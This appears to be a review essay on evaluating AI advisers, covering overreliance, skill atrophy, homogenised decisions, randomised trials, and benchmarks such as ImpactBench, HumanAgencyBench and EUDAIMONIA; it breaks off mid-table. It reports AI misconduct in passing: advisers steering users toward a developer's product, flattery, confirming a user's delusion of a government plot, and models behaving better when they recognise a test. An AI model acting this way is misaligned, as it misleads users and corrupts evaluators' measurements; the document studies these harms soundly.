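# Evaluating AI advisers for harms from use and harms to society

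## AI advisers and the kinds of harm they can do

An AI adviser is an AI system that a person consults before making a judgment or decision that remains their own. For example, someone might ask a chatbot whether a rash needs a doctor, or an official might discuss a budget with one. Most evaluations examine only the model. Iason Gabriel and colleagues called this an "evaluation gap" in a 2024 paper, according to the summary in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026). Evidence that a model gives good answers does not show how it affects the people who use it. They may follow advice they should have rejected, or lose a skill they no longer practise. If enough of them ask the same system, they may also start to think alike.

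### What counts as an adviser

A person who consults an AI adviser still makes the decision. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) discusses proposed software that would tell people the morally best thing to do, given values they had declared beforehand. Even then, the person makes the final decision and can accept the advice without reflection, reject it, ignore it or get a second opinion. An adviser also need not recommend anything. *Self++* (2026), a design framework for extended reality, describes one that presents evidence and the likely consequences of each option and leaves the choice to the user.

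A tool carries out a task that the person has already chosen, such as translating a letter. An agent acts for the person. Gabriel and colleagues define advanced assistants as agents that "plan and execute sequences of actions on behalf of a user", in the words of the MIT AI Risk Repository. A traveller uses a chatbot as an adviser when asking it which of two flights to take, as a tool when having it put the fares into a table, and as an agent when having it buy the ticket. The same chatbot can fill all three roles, so "adviser" describes a use of a system more than a kind of software.

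Usage data also don't separate advice cleanly from tasks. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts ChatGPT messages into "asking" for information or clarification, "doing", where the user wants an output or a finished task, and "expressing" views or feelings. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that asking remains the largest category outside work, and that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as elsewhere. But many "asking" messages only seek a fact, and some responses to "doing" messages contain advice that nobody requested. For example, a manager who has a chatbot draft a performance review also gets a judgment of the employee.

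Surveys give a rough idea of how many people seek advice from chatbots. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. In that survey, 34% of adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 15% used them to decide whether to go to a doctor, the reason closest to advice in the strict sense. The wording of the question probably affects the results a good deal. In *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed another Pew sample four months earlier, 20% of adults said yes when asked whether they use chatbots "to get medical advice".

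Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a sample of 1 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. About 639,000 remained after filtering for unique users, and roughly 6% of those were classed as personal guidance, meaning that users asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives. Health and careers each made up about a quarter of the guidance conversations.

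### Six kinds of risk

*Identifying, Evaluating, and Mitigating Risks of AI Thought Partnerships* (Oktar, Collins and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to sort the harms. It covers "thought partners", AI systems that reason through a problem with a person. The idea comes from *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. A thought partner is meant to do more than most advisers, but most of the framework also applies to a chatbot that answers a single question.

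The framework classifies harms by three levels and two sources of risk. A harm can arise in a single interaction, in one person over time, or across a society. At each level, the source can be performance, when the adviser itself behaves badly, or utilisation, when the way people use the adviser causes harm, even if its advice is good.

| Level | Performance | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| A single interaction | Generic deliberation | Credit assignment |
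| One person over time | User manipulation | Cognitive atrophy |
| Society | Systemic fragility | Homogeneity of thought |

Oktar and colleagues illustrate the grid with a doctor who thinks through triage, diagnosis and treatment with an AI system, and a policymaker who uses one during a financial crisis.

In a single interaction, a poorly trained system can encourage generic deliberation, meaning reasoning that ignores the local setting. For example, a doctor might waste scarce time considering diseases that are common worldwide but rare nearby. The utilisation risk at this level is credit assignment. If the doctor and the system deliberate together and the diagnosis is wrong, it may be unclear who is liable.

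Over a longer period, a system may manipulate its user. In the example, it nudges the policymaker towards policies that benefit the company that built it. Even without manipulation, relying on the system can cause cognitive atrophy. A doctor who always relies on it may get worse at forming diagnostic hypotheses.

For society as a whole, the performance risk is systemic fragility. For example, central banks could rely so heavily on AI systems that an outage disrupts monetary policy. The utilisation risk is homogeneity of thought. If all officials consult the same model, their policies may not reflect local needs and knowledge.

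All six examples are hypothetical. An evaluator can use the grid to decide where to look for harms. Oktar and colleagues suggest ways to measure several of the risks but do not estimate how likely or serious any of them is.

Manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, is in the performance column because the system is at fault, but a test of correctness could easily miss it. For example, if the policymaker asks how to modernise a payments network, the adviser might list four real advantages of a service that its developer sells and leave out a rival that does the same job at half the price. A grader who checks each statement would find no error. To detect the steering, the grader would have to check what the answer omitted, or whether the policymaker's choice shifted towards the developer's product.

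A single harm, such as homogeneity of thought, can be both a utilisation risk and a societal risk, because "utilisation" refers to the harm's source and "societal" to the scale at which it appears. Some classifications are also debatable. For example, a central bank's exposure to an outage comes at least as much from its decision to depend on the system as from any fault in the system, so one could argue that fragility is a utilisation risk.

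### A hospital where every answer is correct

In a hypothetical hospital, 200 doctors all consult the same AI adviser, and every answer it gives is correct. Such a hospital is plausible. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 doctors, 81% used AI professionally, though only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). OpenEvidence, which sells an AI system for doctors, estimates that 40% of US doctors use it daily.

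Harm can begin with the question. A doctor describes an infection and forgets to mention that the patient is allergic to penicillin. The adviser recommends a penicillin, which is the right drug for the case as described, and the doctor prescribes it. This is overreliance: following advice that is wrong, or that the person had good reason to reject. The good reason was in the patient's chart. (A more careful adviser would have asked about allergies, so the border between performance and utilisation is not always sharp.)

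Skill loss, or atrophy, takes longer. It means that a person can do less unaided than they could have done if they had not used the adviser. A trainee can therefore improve every month and still be a case of atrophy, if she would have improved faster by working out diagnoses herself. In the survey that O'Reilly describes, 88% of doctors had at least some concern about AI-related skill loss, and 70% were very or somewhat concerned about the skills of today's students and residents. But worry is weak evidence of skill loss, and the survey did not test anyone's skills.

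Even if the adviser is always right, the atrophy of doctors' skills would harm patients when the system is down, or when a doctor has to notice that the question put to the adviser left out the patient's allergy. If such occasions are rare enough, the adviser's help might be worth the loss of skill. Few people regret the decline of long division by hand, for example.

Correct answers can also make the doctors' choices more alike. Often two treatments are equally defensible. If the adviser always names the same one first, doctors who used to be split between the two may mostly settle on it. No patient gets a wrong treatment, but the hospital can no longer make the comparison that might have shown which one suits its own patients better. The adviser could also favour one manufacturer's drug over equally good ones by always naming it first, without saying anything false.

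Some theoretical work supports the idea that advice can be good for each user and bad for the group. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied decision-makers who screen applicants for jobs or loans. They showed mathematically that the overall quality of decisions can fall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for any one decision-maker in isolation. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues in reply that a single algorithm that pools the information from many separate ones can match or beat them all. On this view, the harm comes from discarding information, which a shared algorithm does not have to do. In the hospital, much therefore depends on whether the adviser uses what the 200 doctors separately know or merely replaces it.

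Medical knowledge could suffer as well. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built an economic model of this process in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, and *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) explains it with the example of a physician. A physician who works through a difficult diagnosis learns about one patient and, as a by-product, adds a little to medical knowledge. Accurate AI recommendations give the individual physician less reason to make that effort, so less is added. Eventually the AI's own advice gets worse, because it draws on the same body of knowledge, and the hospital would start getting wrong answers.

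In the model, this collapse happens only if the advice is above a certain level of accuracy and people cut their effort sharply once they have it. Professional norms or curiosity might keep doctors working on hard cases anyway, but the equations can't establish whether they would.

### Randomised trials, control groups and effect sizes

To find out whether any of this happens in a real hospital, researchers need to know what would have happened to the same people without the adviser. Conversation logs do not contain this counterfactual. Anthropic conceded that its transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the users would have asked instead. Comparing doctors who like the adviser with doctors who avoid it is not much better, because the keen users may be younger, busier or weaker at diagnosis to begin with, which could explain any later gap in performance.

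In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the adviser. The hospital draws lots to choose 100 of its doctors, who use the adviser for six months while the other 100 work without it. The second group is the control group, used to estimate the counterfactual, which is how the first group would have done without the adviser. Because chance decided the groups, they should start out similar on average in age, skill and every other trait, including those nobody recorded. At the end, all 200 doctors diagnose the same cases with the adviser switched off. If the groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, the adviser is the likely cause.

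In a study of AI advice, the control group may still receive advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI financial adviser gave control participants a recommendation on every decision. In each scenario, they chose an option, saw the AI's response, and then submitted a final answer. This condition is a sensible baseline for studying an adviser that sometimes abstains, but it cannot show how people would have chosen without an adviser. These participants also read in the instructions that advising on every decision had been shown to produce better decisions, which may have made them more willing to accept the AI's advice.

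The effect size is how large the difference between the groups is. Say the doctors who had the adviser average 64 out of 100 on the unaided cases and the control group averages 70. The raw effect is a loss of 6 points. To compare trials that use different tests, researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

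d = (average with adviser − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

With a standard deviation of 12, d is −0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor in the adviser group does worse than about 69% of the control group. A common rule of thumb counts 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, but a small effect on fatal errors matters more than a large effect on quiz scores.

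A random draw never balances two groups perfectly, so researchers also report a confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. In this example, the usual 95% interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a loss of about 9. With only ten doctors in each group, the same 6-point gap would be compatible with no effect.

Randomizing individual doctors works reasonably well for testing how an AI adviser affects their skills, but badly for testing whether it makes their treatment choices more alike. Doctors on the same ward talk, so the control group may pick up the treatments the adviser recommends most often from colleagues. Statisticians call this interference. To avoid it, a trial would have to randomize whole hospitals, and it would need many of them.

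## Why a good benchmark score does not rule out these harms

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that scores a model's outputs, usually without any human user. Many medical benchmarks, for example, consist of multiple-choice questions from licensing exams. A model could answer every one of them correctly and still be the adviser in the hypothetical hospital, where doctors lose skill and drift towards the same treatments. The argument runs as follows:

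1. A capability benchmark scores a model's answers to fixed prompts.
2. Harms such as overreliance, atrophy and homogenisation (a loss of variety across people) depend on how people respond to the answers, how long they keep using the adviser and how many of them use the same one.
3. A model's capability does not reliably predict any of those things.
4. Therefore, a high benchmark score leaves these harms unmeasured.

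An AI adviser with a high benchmark score may do no harm, but people would need other evidence to know that.

### What benchmarks measure

Most language-model benchmarks score answers to fixed prompts. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 81% scored at least some answers by exact matching, which checks whether the output is identical to a reference answer, and only 13% used any human ratings. Even human raters usually judge the answer without seeing what the person who asked does next.

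Some tests do simulate a whole consultation, in which the model has to take a medical history. But Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* that these simulations still begin from scenarios that researchers designed, whereas a real patient may open with something vague or misleading. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 critiques of benchmarks, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem, a "one-time testing logic" that does not account for how models interact with people.

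Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. Reasoning can't be measured directly, the way a ruler measures height, so researchers infer it from performance on tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

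Many benchmarks give readers little basis for judging their validity. In the review by Bean and colleagues, about 22% of the papers did not define what they were measuring. Of the definitions in the other papers, 47.8% were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" often are. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in the rest a reader can't easily tell whether a model's two-point lead is due to chance. These figures are somewhat rough, because the experts agreed only moderately when two coded the same paper. Benchmarks published since 2024 may be better.

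Discriminant validity, a test's ability to distinguish what it is meant to measure from other traits, is a particular problem for safety tests. Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so a model's "safety" score can rise simply because the model has become more capable.

An average score can also hide a change in the kind of error. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well six frontier models judged the urgency of medical cases. On the original prompts, 81.8% of their answers were within the acceptable range. Accuracy dropped by only 3.1 points when the prompts used patients' language and the models could answer in their own words. But with more natural wording, the models erred more towards underestimating urgency when the patient gave few details, and towards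 overestimating it when the prompt included objective findings.

Better benchmarks would solve only part of this problem, because people can still misinterpret the score on a valid test. A licensing exam may be a valid test of medical knowledge, but a model's score on it is not evidence that patients make better decisions after asking the model.

### Users, time and scale

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers and uses misinformation to explain them. At the capability layer, evaluators test the system itself, for instance by counting how often it produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study the people who use it. Whether anyone believes a false statement depends on who reads it, in what setting, and whether the application labels it clearly. At the systemic impact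 layer, they study institutions and society, for instance whether the public loses trust in shared media.

Overreliance belongs to the human interaction layer because it consists of how a person uses the advice. Atrophy belongs there too, but evaluators have to follow the same people over time to find it. Homogenisation appears only at the systemic layer, since each person's choice can look sensible on its own.

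Some effects are also too small to detect in individual users. Suppose an adviser makes each user one percentage point more likely to pick the first of two equally good options. A trial with 200 people would almost certainly miss this, but among 10 million users it would change about 100,000 choices.

Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient". When they surveyed the available safety evaluations in October 2023, most were at the capability layer. They also note that the boundaries between layers are gradual. Manipulation is therefore a partial exception to the argument, since a grader can spot some manipulative wording from the output alone. But Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* that a test with one question and one answer may miss manipulation, because some behaviour becomes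 harmful only through repetition.

The same answer can also be safe for one person and dangerous for another. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event. The chatbot recommends a moderate calorie deficit and regular exercise, which is reasonable advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could seriously harm a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

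To measure how information about the user changes safety ratings, researchers collected health and finance advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to score answers against written criteria, rated each answer for safety on a seven-point scale. It gave the answers about 5 when it knew nothing about the user, but about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", when it saw the profile of a highly vulnerable user. The gap did not fully close when the prompt included the details that users said they would disclose. The researchers did not check the judge's scores against a large set of expert ratings, and no real user acted on the advice, so the finding that ratings fell is more trustworthy than the size of the fall.

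Some harms can affect ordinary users. *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (Economides, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a manager with an ambiguous decision to make. A fluent, authoritative answer may be correct in every detail and still discourage the manager from seeking other opinions. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often this happens.

### Why the most accurate adviser may add no value

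An AI adviser can be more accurate than an expert and still fail to improve the expert's decisions. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) studies cases in which an expert decides first, sees the AI's recommendation, and then keeps or changes the decision. The advice can improve a decision only if it contradicts the expert. Even then, the expert may reject good advice or accept bad advice, and resolving the disagreement takes time.

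For a case in which the two disagree, their formula for the expected loss is:

loss = p × (loss from the adviser's answer) + (1 − p) × (loss from the expert's answer) + α

Here p is the probability that the expert accepts the advice, and α is the loss from working through the disagreement. If the advice matches the expert's original answer, the loss is that of the original answer.

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans and gets 90 right. Each error adds 1 unit of loss and each disagreement adds 0.2. She accepts half of the advice that contradicts her, and is no better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

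Adviser A would get 94 of the scans right by itself. It correctly reads 8 of the 10 scans she gets wrong but misreads 4 that she gets right, so it disagrees with her on 12 scans. On average, she fixes 4 errors and makes 2 new ones, which leaves 8. The disagreements add another 2.4 units, for a total of 10.4, slightly worse than the 10 she would have had without the adviser.

Adviser B would get only 80 scans right if it had to read them all. But it gives advice only on one type of fracture that she often misses. It contradicts her 6 times and is right every time, and she fixes 3 of those errors on average.

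| | Adviser's accuracy alone | Disagreements | Errors left | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | – | 0 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Adviser A | 94% | 12 | 8 | 10.4 |
| Adviser B | 80% | 6 | 7 | 8.2 |

A would be better than no adviser if a disagreement were less than a sixth as bad as an error, or if the radiologist accepted all of A's advice. A benchmark that reported scores of 94% and 80% would not show whether either condition held.

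Wolczynski and colleagues tested their approach on real datasets with simulated experts. Their results show that the problem can arise, but not how common it is. The formula also applies better to a radiologist than to someone who asks a chatbot before forming any opinion.

### Medical advice with and without a human user

Better evidence about ordinary chatbot users comes from a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Each participant worked through one or two of ten scenarios that doctors wrote. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

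Participants were randomly assigned to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group. Control participants could use whatever they normally would at home, and most relied on internet searches or their own knowledge.

When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people who used the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

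Part of the loss occurred because users left out necessary information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message was incomplete. Across the whole trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their score when given the full scenario. Many users then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models named 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third of these were correct.

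Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

The trial has clear limits. The participants acted out written scenarios, mostly about common conditions, and were not worried about their own symptoms. The models date from 2024 and are far behind today's best. A newer model might ask better questions and explain its suggestions more clearly.

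A small test from July 2026 suggests that newer models still have part of the problem. Hua and colleagues gave three models vague opening messages from four fictional patients. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model offered advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. One patient wrote about vomiting and possible food poisoning, and turned out to be a diabetic who had skipped an insulin dose. None of the three models initially asked about chronic illness or medication.

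When the models were given a short instruction to ask questions first, the 9 cases fell to 0, so at least some of this behaviour is easy to change. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication in its first reply. The test covered four patients with one run per condition, which is too few to show how common such failures are.

Models and their users also perform differently outside medicine. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared how well people alone, two models alone, and people with a model's help answered 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. Working alone, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, but people using GPT-4o scored only 5 to 9 points higher than people using Llama-3.1-8b. Users made some questions ambiguous,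 but they also caught some of the models' mistakes, and the weaker model made more mistakes to catch.

Across questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy when it answered alone and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation would have been at least 0.88 if the two accuracies had really been the same, so random variation in the measurements would explain only a small part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation. Benchmarks still contain some information about how users will fare, since 0.45 is well above zero and the stronger model produced better results on average.

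All of these studies concern short interactions. There is much less evidence on whether capability predicts atrophy or homogenisation, and these harms could even increase with capability. In the economic model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, for instance, highly accurate advice leads people to stop making the effort that produces new knowledge. If that is right, a high benchmark score would be a reason for more concern about these effects.

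### Objections

Benchmarks are still useful, because wrong advice is a major harm and tests of outputs catch it. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes NOHARM, a benchmark of 100 clinical cases developed with a panel of 29 physicians. The share of responses with the potential to cause severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT 5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. That difference should matter to anyone choosing between the two models for medical advice.

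A bad score on a test like NOHARM is a good reason not to use a model as an adviser. A good score is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the test does not cover what patients fail to mention or what they do with the response.

Better advisers might also reduce harm overall, even if people rely on them too much. Suppose one adviser is wrong 10% of the time and its users follow half of the wrong advice, so they make 5 bad decisions per 100 questions. A better adviser is wrong only 2% of the time, but its users have come to trust it and follow 90% of the wrong advice. They make 1.8 bad decisions per 100 questions, fewer than the first group, even though they are more likely to follow wrong advice when they get it.

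Something like this may already happen among doctors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) analysed 736 paired decisions about skin conditions by 46 physicians. The physicians became more accurate with the model's help but sometimes relied on it when it was wrong.

For harm from wrong advice, this objection seems to me hard to answer.

High accuracy is weaker evidence against skill atrophy or homogenisation than against harms from wrong answers, because both can grow even when every answer is right. The benefits of AI advice may well outweigh these harms, but researchers would have to measure both to find out. An average benefit could also hide losses among vulnerable users.

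Finally, simulated users might close the gap between benchmark scores and results with real users, at much lower cost than human trials. ImpactBench already scores models in conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. Evidence is mixed on how well such simulations predict human results. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did. The simulated patients' results were also unrelated to which scenarios real people found difficult.

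Chang and colleagues had more success after training a simulator on some of their human conversations. On questions the simulator had not seen, the training raised the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy by more than 0.2. Simulators may therefore become a good substitute for people in short question-and-answer tasks, if researchers keep checking them against real users. But to predict how much skill a doctor loses in six months, a simulator would need data from doctors followed for that long.

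## Scoring model behaviour, conversation logs and user ratings

Trials that follow people for months are slow and expensive, so most evaluations of AI advisers use proxies, which are easily observed measures that stand in for the outcome of interest. Three especially cheap proxies are scores for a model's behaviour in test conversations, signs of harm in logs of real conversations, and counts of users' thumbs-up ratings. A proxy is useful only if it predicts what happens to people. For example, if a model scores well on "encourages learning", its users should learn more than the users of a model that scores badly.

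### How ImpactBench scores a model

ImpactBench, which Archiwaranguprok and colleagues released in October 2026, turns an expert's concern into a score in five steps:

1. Experts describe a behaviour that they think helps or harms users, and cite evidence for it. The team also takes criteria from existing benchmarks.
2. A language model drafts metrics from these sources, and experts on the team revise them. Each metric names one behaviour that a reader could spot in a transcript, such as inviting the user to weigh the options, and marks it as desirable or undesirable.
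3. Another model writes three scenarios for each metric, with a teenage and an adult version of each. For example, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course and asks the AI to choose.
4. A third model plays the user for up to six turns, with hidden instructions to provoke a failure. On the third turn, the learner might stress that enrolment closes soon.
5. An LLM judge receives the transcript and the definition of the behaviour, and decides whether the behaviour occurred. The tested model passes if a desirable behaviour is present or an undesirable one is absent. A model that only compared the two courses would fail, because it never invited the learner to think about them.

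The first version has 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. Testing ten models on six scenarios per metric produced 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. They differed much more in how often they avoided undesirable behaviour, from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

Models scored lowest on learning and skill development, showing desirable behaviour in 45.9% of conversations and avoiding undesirable behaviour in only 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. Claude first asked for the student's own ideas, but under more pressure it wrote the entire essay.

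This is relevant to atrophy, but it only shows that models will do a student's work when pushed. ImpactBench's public "nutrition label" gives GPT-5.6 Luna an F for promoting learning, although no real student took part in the test. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that passing a metric for supporting users' agency does not show that users become more autonomous or better learners.

### Single messages and real conversations

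Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, chose a narrower target: whether a model supports people's capacity to shape their own future. They test six behaviours:

- asking clarifying questions
- avoiding manipulation of the user's values
- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- maintaining social boundaries

For each behaviour, the benchmark has 500 user messages written by a language model. The tested model replies once to each message, and a judge starts from ten points and deducts some for each listed fault. In one test, a student asks for help understanding why a statistic keeps falling, but doesn't want the answer stated directly. A reply that explained the reason anyway scored 0, while one that suggested a small experiment and asked guiding questions scored 10.

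Across 25 models, average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for avoiding value manipulation. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. Scores also changed abruptly between releases, so an evaluator can't assume that a new release behaves like the last one. Three Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%.

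Some tests are quite far from ordinary advice. Sturgeon and colleagues wanted to measure value manipulation without triggering safety filters, so they invented users who care about something arbitrary, such as palindromes, and must choose between that and a conventional benefit such as money. A model loses points if it steers the user towards the money. It is unclear whether a model that does this would also steer people on politics or medical treatment.

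*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) started instead from real messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The benchmark covers social behaviours such as flattery, claiming to have emotions, and failing to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. A series of LLM judges searched 3.2 million messages for ones where ChatGPT's reply broke a rule, and 322 were left after the researchers removed duplicates and other unsuitable messages. Models then produced another 647 by rewriting messages that had nearly qualified. Each of the 969 messages comes with a list of rules that a reply might break, for a total of 3,147 checks.

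The test uses real messages, which makes it more realistic, but they aren't a representative sample because the researchers kept the ones that provoke violations. Grok-4.7 had the lowest violation rate of 26 models, at 13.8%. That figure helps compare models, but it doesn't estimate how often Grok breaks the rules in everyday use.

Longer conversations are also difficult to evaluate. Huang and colleagues tested models on 229 real conversations of two to five turns, giving each model the conversation up to a certain message and scoring its reply. But the users had been responding to ChatGPT, so they could not react to anything the tested model wrote. ImpactBench's users do react to the tested model, but they are simulated.

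Researchers also disagree about what good behaviour is. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) penalises advice that comforts people instead of helping them. For example, someone who has just lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. It would be bad to suggest taking time to process the loss without mentioning filing for unemployment benefits. To score a reply, raters imagine deleting every purely supportive sentence and check whether a useful answer remains.

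GPT-5.6 Terra failed an ImpactBench test because it told a user with a job offer to "Turn down this offer." On Ariel and Laban's benchmark, a model can fail by giving too little direction. An adviser can meet both standards by explaining the practical steps and leaving the choice to the user. But training a model to pass only one of the tests could easily make it worse at the other.

Capability also seems to predict some of these behaviours and not others. Ariel and Laban found that more capable models replaced help with comfort much less often (a correlation of −0.71 across 15 models). On EUDAIMONIA, however, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra broke more rules than Grok-4.7, although both are more capable by a standard index.

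### Errors in behavioural scores

An LLM judge can misread a conversation, so Archiwaranguprok and colleagues checked ImpactBench's judge by asking 19 outside experts to review conversations for 18 of the metrics. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.667, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

This is decent agreement, but the evidence is thin. Only 36 of the reviewed conversations had more than one expert reviewer, and 791 metrics had no outside review. The experts also disagreed among themselves. On whether a model helped a learner step by step, two experts gave the same verdict only 44.4% of the time. Of the four metrics on which the researchers could compare experts, this one had the lowest agreement and is the closest to measuring atrophy.

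Some scores may reflect a flaw in the test. On metrics for intruding on users' planning, the judge scored all ten models as showing the undesirable behaviours in every conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they need to audit the rubric and the judge before blaming the models.

The choice of judge could affect the scores too. ImpactBench's judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten tested models. It came second on both overall measures, just behind GPT-5.6 Terra. These models may really behave better, but a judge from another company would help to rule out bias towards them. Huang and colleagues ran that check on EUDAIMONIA, and the ranking of models hardly changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Claude as the judge.

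LLM judges can agree with each other and still differ from human raters. When Ariel and Laban had outside raters score how badly comfort had displaced help, two human raters agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.79) but less well with LLM judges (0.49). In HumanAgencyBench, however, the judge agreed with the average of several crowdworkers better than a single crowdworker agreed with the others. A judge's reliability apparently depends on the behaviour being scored, so a good result for one metric is weak evidence that the judge will be reliable on another.

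Simulated users are another source of error. Experts on the ImpactBench team rated 81% of a sample of its simulated users as somewhat or very realistic. But simulated users can seem plausible and still behave differently from real ones. The simulated patients, for example, named the right condition far more often than real participants did. ImpactBench's users were also unusually pushy, putting significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71% of the sampled conversations. The failure rates therefore come from a stress test, and less insistent users would probably see fewer failures.

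Six turns are also too few to observe harms, such as dependence, that build up over hundreds of conversations. A deployed product may have memory and extra instructions that the tested model lacked.

Once a benchmark is public, developers can train their models to pass it. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026 but kept the longer conversations secret. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released that September, had the lowest violation rates on both the public messages and the secret conversations. This is good evidence that the models had not simply memorised the test, but it doesn't rule out training on similar messages, because the secret conversations come from the same collection and test the same rules.

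Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could not determine how often this happened. If a model is more careful during evaluations than with real users, its score will be too good.

Even without these errors, a score for a model's behaviour would not measure how that behaviour affects people. In experiments on manipulation, for instance, the frequency of manipulative cues did not reliably predict persuasion.

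### Signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations

Conversation logs have an advantage over simulations because the users are real. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy first when they care more about nature, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't reflect their view.

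A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation could have one of these effects. They compare it to a doctor's power over a patient, since the doctor controls access to drugs and much of what the patient knows about the illness. This power creates potential for disempowerment, but whether any occurs depends on how the doctor uses it.

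One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of disempowerment potential. In conversations rated moderate or severe, it also checked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

| Kind | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual disempowerment |
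|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms that the user is the target of a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
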